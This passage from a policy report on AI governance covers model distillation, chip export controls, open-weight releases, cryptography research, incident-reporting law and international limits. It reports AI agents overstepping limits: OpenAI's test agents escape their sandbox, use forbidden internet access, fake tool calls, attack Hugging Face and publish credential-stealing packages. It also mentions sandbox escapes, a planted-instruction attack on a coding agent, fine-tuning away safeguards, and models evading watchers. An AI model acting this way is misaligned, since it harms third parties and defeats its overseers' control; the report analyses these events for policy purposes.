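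Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million conversations with Claude. That averages about 670 conversations per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. A per-account limit would therefore miss much of this copying of the model. The developer has to look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment details or near-identical prompts.

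Goldstein describes this as an attempt to hack the chatbot's "brain" and worries that a rival could disable the guardrails of US models. Distillation doesn't change the original model or its guardrails. The danger is that the copy may have the original's skills without its refusals, since whoever trains the copy chooses which answers to train it on.

Blocking accounts stops further collection, but the developer can't get back the answers it has already given. Detection therefore mostly makes distillation slower and more expensive. It can also affect honest customers, since researchers who generate large datasets can look like copiers. Staged release helps too, because a company cannot easily distil a model that it cannot query. Some developers also hide most of a model's written reasoning, which makes the outputs less useful for training but makes it harder for customers to see how the model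 reached an answer.

### Chip export controls

A company can develop a capability independently, without access to the original model. Governments can only restrict the inputs it needs, and chips are the easiest of these to control. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

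Huang said that Nvidia had complied with US export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the smuggler might be a "customers' customers' customer".

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Chips often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and Huang said Nvidia came to think Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

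The testimony establishes that smuggling happens but gives little idea of its scale. Smuggling is also only one way around the controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips never enter China, so customs inspections would not detect this use.

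Even controls that nobody evaded might delay a competitor less than their supporters hope, because catching up can take much less computing power than leading. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index together with estimates of how much computing power went into training each model:

| Model | Released | Score | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
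| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China, open-weight) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the computing power. Epoch AI calls its figures for the two US models speculative, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. Better training methods probably explain part of the reduction, and distillation may too.

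Chip controls may limit the number of agents a country can run more than the quality of its best model, because each copy needs chips for as long as it runs. This matters for a large cyberattack, which might use thousands of agents.

Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales and subject honest buyers in third countries to more checks and delays. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help find smuggled chips but would do nothing about remote use.

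### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

All the measures described so far are meant to keep a capability within a small group. They stop being useful once anyone can download a model that is just as good, so their value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The most recent figures are from machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. The newest estimate for cybersecurity alone is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

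| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
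| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General capability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

AISI found the gap between open and closed models shrinking in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI found the general gap growing slightly. They used different tests and periods, so both could be right. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have.

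The measured lag also depends on the date. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model is released, then drops.

Restricting a model to trusted customers keeps its capability from the public until the restriction ends or an equally capable open-weight model appears, whichever comes first. If such a model appears after six months, a year of restricted access provides only six months of protection. The developer can gain more time by letting defenders use the model before announcing it, since these comparisons use only closed models that are public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

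In June, Andrew Strait of AISI expected open models to match Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 was already available by August 21, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged it capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had built Anthropic's business. So the public had a model almost as good at hacking as Mythos Preview within five months of that model's limited release. The best closed models had improved by October, with two at 171, but GLM-5.3 is no less useful to an attacker whose target has not fixed its software.

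Even a lag of a few months can be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. In late August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that they had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The benefit depends on how many organisations use the time, and those without access to the restricted models are less equipped to do so.

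### Why a released model cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can update it, filter its inputs and outputs, close an abusive customer's account or withdraw the model. After it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to copies on other people's computers. It can delete the original file and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep, modify and share it. A licence that forbids misuse has little effect on people willing to break it. Releasing a safer version does not help either, because people can keep using the first one.

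The only safeguard built into a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests, and people can remove it with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. AISI therefore describes openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attacks during training, so that the model learned to keep its safeguards through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to the attacker's method could defeat such defences. The defender has to anticipate, before release, all the methods an attacker might try.

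Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer.

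But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt. This is a serious limitation for agents, because an agent with a search tool can look up what its model never learned. Filtering also seems much less suitable for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a good general assistant, but finding a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing one or writing good software.

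### The arguments over open release

Supporters of open release can point out that releasing another open model often adds little risk. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. Withholding Ergo would have kept very little from attackers and left people who wanted an open model more dependent on Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

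One weakness of the argument is that it never applies to the most capable open model, which someone has to release first. Each time a developer does so, the next release at the same level looks harmless. A series of small steps can therefore spread a capability that nobody would have agreed to release all at once.

Open weights also protect users from losing access the way Anthropic's customers did after the US government's order in June, because such an order can't cut off a model on a customer's own machine. But the developer can't shut down a dangerous copy there either, including one that an agent has made of itself.

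Outside research depends on open weights too. Researchers used them for the Fudan self-replication tests and for work on tamper-resistance, which involved retraining models in ways that companies rarely allow on their own systems. Price is another advantage. The Decoder reports that the open models AISI tested are much cheaper to run than closed ones with similar hacking skills. The lower price helps criminal gangs as well as small companies defending themselves.

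Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the open model it used to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. This is good evidence against a blanket ban, but weaker evidence for publishing ever more capable models, because trusted access to a closed model might have met the same need.

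Opponents also worry that nobody can watch how people use an open model. Goldstein writes that anyone using one to work on weapons would do so "under a veil of darkness". By contrast, Anthropic could notice 24,000 suspicious accounts because every conversation passed through its servers. AISI's evidence covers what open models can do in tests, not how many attacks people have carried out with them, which would be hard to count for the reason Goldstein gives.

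The case for open release seems strong for a model that is no more capable than those already public. It is much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous skill, since a developer can delay publishing the weights but cannot recall them afterwards. Few developers would have to wait at any one time, but they would include those with the most to gain from publishing.

### The dispute over cryptography research

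AI models can also make discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so the remedy is to switch to different methods. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

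Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every laboratory agreed. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

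In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one.

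This was a change from July, when Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, which is probably why Anthropic was willing to publish them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports the argument, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months. However, those companies are two of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, so others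 may need longer.

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. A discovery is harder to guard than a model because a mathematical method might fit in a few pages or in one employee's memory, while the weights of a large model may take days to copy over a slow connection. Even knowing that a weakness exists helps other researchers decide where to look.

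VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. Officials may well have to keep the details of a weakness secret, but the case for keeping the rules for rejecting a model secret seems weaker. Developers cannot plan for rules they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them fairly.

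The findings only need to stay secret until the systems at risk have new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer, and they have to make the change without knowing exactly what the companies found.

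## Laws on incident reporting, security standards and liability

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no US law clearly required OpenAI to report it to the government. Federal law does not require AI developers to report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, but these mostly cover incidents that kill or injure someone. European law probably did require a report, though this could be disputed.

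### The attack under state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the definition against the Hugging Face attack. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
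- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the deception category could apply. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, and OpenAI had not designed it to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, but METR later discovered faked tool calls, which make deception easier to show. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because breaking into a company that hosts datasets is far less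 harmful than killing 50 people. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They also object to the rule's design because a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk until somebody investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal research model used that many. The threshold may already be too high, since Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute is below it.

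If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. (The limit is 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.) OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until January 2027.

An incident report under SB 53 could be very short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and a brief description. The law gives the state no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not with other developers who might have the same weakness.

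### The attack under EU law

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why this duty is less certain than it sounds. Lawmakers first wrote the act for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

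Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed, also includes them. Under the code, a developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces the reporting rules, so developers have good reason to follow its interpretation.

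The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. The act probably still covers the attack because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, two days before the intrusion began. A model needs only to have contributed indirectly for the incident to be covered. LawAI argues that once Sol triggered the duty to report, the report had to cover the internal model too. An identical attack by internal models alone might not be reportable.

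OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Another reason may be that Hugging Face had already made the July attack public.

| Law | Did it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
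|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Doubtful | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Doubtful, and not yet in force | The state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Probably, through GPT-5.6 Sol | European AI Office | Without undue delay; five days under the code |
| US federal law | No duty on AI developers | Nobody | None |

A federal rule on cyber incidents is pending, but according to Goryachev it covers operators of critical infrastructure, not AI laboratories. The White House has a voluntary framework for overseeing powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final version has no process for reporting incidents publicly. Officials showed the framework to companies at a meeting in early August and did not let them photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory.

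### Proposals for standards, reports and staff

In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both the security of AI laboratories and their regulation. According to a summary of the commentary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, the remedy includes enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger requirements to evaluate models.

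Enforceable containment standards are the most direct response to what went wrong. A rule requiring someone to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each test could have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents, but it would have done less to stop OpenAI's agents, which used unknown flaws. To address that case, a standard would need to limit shared services and require staff to pause a run after a serious alert. Klonick argues that the July attack was mostly a result of corner-cutting, which supports this kind of rule, though she also warns that hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

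*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses on information. It calls for standard procedures for reporting incidents that involve internal models, a common format for security alerts about agents, and "safety cases" for high-stakes uses, in which a developer sets out its evidence that a system is safe enough. It also lists questions for Congress. Some are about the attack itself, such as how long the agents were outside their environment and whether OpenAI followed its own rules for escalating incidents. Reports from OpenAI and METR have since answered several of these.

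Three questions about the whole industry are still mostly unanswered: how often each company's internal agents acted outside their permitted limits in the past year; how many of those events the company disclosed to a government, a victim or the public; and which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of its successor. Congress could ask companies all of this now, without passing a law.

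CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) also calls for mandatory reporting. It recommends that the White House framework cover models that a company uses only internally, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones. It further recommends guidance that companies working together on alignment in good faith will not break antitrust law.

CNAS particularly emphasizes government staffing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, gets about $10 million a year, while the UK AI Security Institute gets about $88 million. Three think tanks, including CNAS, have recommended between $59 million and $100 million for CAISI. The other proposals seem to depend on adequate staffing, since a detailed report about faked tool calls is of little use to an agency if nobody there can interpret it.

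All three proposals therefore call for reporting. Mehta's adds binding containment standards, while IAPS and CNAS ask for more technical capacity in government.

LawAI has drafted the most detailed changes to an incident-reporting law, California's SB 53. The governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments to the law's definition of a reportable incident, and LawAI suggests basing it on events that a developer can observe instead of judgements about risk. Developers would have to report when a model circumvents its controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, or when someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no harm follows. They would also have to keep evidence for five years, and the state could compel records and testimony.

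Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' forbidden internet access in May, more than six weeks before the attack. But models get round controls in small ways all the time during training, so the definition could also produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine many reports into periodic summaries, which should help.

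### Singapore's principles for agents

A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, covering an agent from design to use. Under these principles, designers should apply least privilege, give the agent a traceable identity and make its actions auditable. Before deployment, testers should validate the agent and check how it copes with attackers and other agents. During operation, people should be able to monitor, understand, interrupt and oversee it.

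These principles cover mistakes made before an incident, while the American state laws mostly apply after one. For example, testing agents together might have revealed that OpenAI's agents would set up a message board. But a laboratory in a hurry could ignore the principles, since there is no fine for doing so. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo describes the country as a small state that has to balance adoption with safety, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

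Guidance like this could still become a binding standard elsewhere, because few legislatures could write detailed containment rules without help.

### Who answers for an act nobody ordered

A person who used an unknown flaw to break into another company's systems would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the law is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in. A court cannot convict an agent, so it would have to find that a person or company had the necessary intent. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, no court has yet said how to do this.

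Ballard Spahr suggests that a prosecutor could use the act's recklessness provision. Running a very capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some route to the internet, might count as ignoring a known risk. However, the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers, so the prosecutor would also have to persuade the court to treat the agents' choices as the company's own.

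LawAI thinks prosecutors should test the argument anyway. It also wants Congress to extend the act to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through an agent, which would remove the problem.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a related case, a court held that when an AI tool helps a user navigate a website, the user is the one accessing the site, at least on the facts of that case. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) reports that the answer may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the website. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much, because its agents ran on its own machines and no customer had sent them anywhere.

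A victim can also sue for negligence without proving intent, but must show that the defendant did not take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that developers will say nobody could have foreseen the exact chain of events, and argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. The defence is weaker than it was a year ago, because any developer that now runs hacking tests knows that agents may leave the sandbox, even if it can't predict how.

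Negligence claims are also limited because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, and most of the harm from agents so far has been to data, systems and staff time.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes the stricter approach of treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Under US law, someone who carries on such an activity, such as blasting with explosives, is generally liable for the resulting harm however careful they were. A victim would not have to prove what the developer should have foreseen. Strict liability suits a test in which a company deliberately switches off a model's safeguards much better than it suits an ordinary business using a coding agent to update a date library. It could also lead companies to run fewer dangerous tests, and they might then release models whose abilities they don't know.

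In ordinary use, several parties may share the blame. If a stranger plants an instruction in the coding agent's inbox and the agent follows it by emailing them private settings, the stranger is the main culprit but may be impossible to find. The company that deployed the agent chose its permissions, and the developer sold a model that follows planted instructions. The company seems the natural first defendant because it could most easily have restricted the email tool. It could try to recover some of the damages from the developer if its contract allows that.

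### Safe harbours and candour

A company that reports an incident gives evidence to its regulator and possibly to people who will sue it. Critics of mandatory reporting worry that this punishes honest companies. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the current voluntary system, in which companies that disclose more receive more scrutiny.

A company can also protect itself by not looking for problems. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, but only of the assessments they choose to do, so a developer that does fewer has less to disclose. Fines can also discourage looking. Anthropic would have had much less reason to search its old transcripts if each incident it found had led to a fine. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

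The other common remedy is a safe harbour, which shields companies that report incidents from some or all penalties. Aviation is the usual model. American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can often avoid a penalty, but not for deliberate acts, crimes or accidents. The EU offers less protection. A report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but it does not prevent a fine. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat developers that report every incident as acting in good faith. CNAS proposes extending a 2015 US law on sharing cyber-threat information to cover AI risks, including misalignment.

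A safe harbour gets companies to report incidents by giving up the power to punish them for what they report. A broad one might have protected OpenAI from any penalty for letting its test run continue for a week after the June alert. If it also blocked private lawsuits, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses from OpenAI's mistake. A narrower version seems better. It could waive fines for companies that report early, except those that knew of the danger and carried on, and it could still let victims sue. Companies would disclose less than under the broad version, but nobody knows how much less.

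Even when reporting is honest, fewer incident reports may not mean fewer escape attempts. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that escapes can appear to stop because the model no longer tries or because it tries only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases.

### Ageing rules and small firms

Fixed rules can go out of date quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident already fit general-purpose models poorly when lawmakers applied it to them, and SB 53's computing threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. LawAI proposes letting California add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation and attaching the reporting duty to the developer, whatever the model's size. This would give officials more discretion but leave companies less certain of their obligations. The White House framework allows too much discretion.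 One person told Axios that its definition of a frontier model amounts to the government telling companies that they will know one when they make it.

Compliance also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. This is a weak objection to the current reporting laws, which cover few developers and require only a short description, but a stronger one to mandatory audits and containment standards. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill whose requirements would vary with the size of the developer. But size is an imperfect guide to danger. Irregular, whose test environments were behind the Anthropic and Meta incidents, is far smaller than its customers. Rules for hazardous tests should probably apply to anyone who runs them.

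### Prospects after the elections

Some politicians responded within days of the attack. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). On August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on the House subcommittee that covers cybersecurity, gave the keynote at an event on containment failures hosted by LawAI and CSIS. At the event, Arnold called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory ones, backed by powers to investigate (LawAI, 2026).

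Companies also asked for rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, first asked OpenAI to share its records voluntarily, then eight days later supported mandatory disclosure across the industry, Goryachev writes. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national requirements on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

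AI companies disagree with some campaigners over who should write the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups insist that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and that states remain free to go further. Companies would prefer not to report the same incident to several governments. SB 53 already partly addresses this, since California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

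In June, Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Congress could use as a starting point. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. An economic argument may be the most likely to appeal to the administration. Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, argues that strong security standards would speed up the adoption of agents. Many institutions, especially in government, are slow to use agents because of legitimate worries about security.

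In a March comment to CAISI, CNAS (2026) predicted that without mature security frameworks, adoption would either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forced a correction. Another March comment, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), proposed a technical design for overseeing agents as they run, with incident reporting built in. These arguments support standards and guidance more clearly than penalties, so they might lead to a law that companies welcome but that does little for victims.

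Other proposals would place government oversight inside the laboratories. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) would require embedded independent reviewers immediately, while a bipartisan commission works out the remaining measures. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, with examiners who check that each company has the safeguards its level requires. An examiner at OpenAI might have questioned the decision to continue the run in June, when an incident report would have come too late. But examiners need to understand the systems they review, and the laboratories have far more money to hire people who do.

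## International limits and a slower pace of development

A national law does not bind a developer in another country, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Several proposals would therefore have governments or rival companies accept limits together.

### Suleyman's ten steps

The broadest programme is the list of ten steps that ends *The Coming Wave*. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs summarise it in a 2024 review of the book, Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*:

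1. Fund much more work on technical safety, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit safety measures to check that they work.
3. Buy time by slowing development, perhaps with export controls.
4. Get critics to build technology themselves.
5. Get companies to pursue a social purpose as well as profit.
6. Have governments build technology, set standards and employ their own experts.
7. Negotiate international agreements, as governments did for nuclear weapons.
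8. Win the support of the people who work on frontier technologies.
9. Build a public movement for containment.
10. Make the other nine steps reinforce each other.

Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the book's "most provocative and problematic aspect" and find many of them naive. They think the Apollo comparison misunderstands the problem. Putting a man on the moon was daunting, but they see AI safety as more like ending poverty, which an engineering project can't simply complete. They are less critical of steps six and seven, which European and American lawmakers had begun to act on, but they doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI everywhere.

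The Apollo criticism seems right about safety as a whole, though some safety work, such as sealing a test environment, is ordinary engineering with a clear measure of success. The doubt about detection is more serious, because steps three and seven depend on knowing what other countries are doing, and the ten steps include no method for finding out.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI as a matter of national security and argues that voluntary pauses by companies are unlikely to stop the race. Two of the three parts of its strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by tracking chips, guarding weights and having companies screen for malicious use. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making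 advanced chips at home in case a conflict cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

The third part, deterrence, is the most original. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that rushes to build one endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and may become strong enough to dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, by secretly disrupting its training runs or bombing its data centres. A state that expects sabotage should not bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

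One objection is that deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to come before a rival reaches superintelligence, and nobody can reliably tell how close a rival is. A state could act too early and start a war over an ordinary data centre, or wait too long and face an opponent it can no longer stop.

As a partial reply, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, allow some transparency into data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. These measures should reduce misunderstandings and casualties. But they also list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no final solution.

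The threat could also encourage secrecy. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which makes its progress harder to judge. Deterrence also does little about accidents, because it works by influencing what governments intend. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A foreign threat might still lead a government to supervise its laboratories more closely.

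### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

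| Articles | Subject | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Purpose | No party develops or deploys an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| III | Government | A council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus; a technical body handles details |
| IV | Training | No new training above 10²⁴ operations; US and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²²; no further training of existing models above 10²³ |
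| V | Existing chips | Within 120 days, countries place every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in declared facilities |
| VI | New chips | Monitors follow AI chips from the factory to a declared facility; sales to countries outside the treaty need an exception |
| VII | Use of chips | Inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements check what chips are doing; operators switch off any that nobody can verify |
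| VIII–IX | Research | No banned research into more capable general AI or more efficient AI chips; auditors and interviews check compliance |
| X | Detection | Countries share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and open suspected sites within 24 hours of an approved request |
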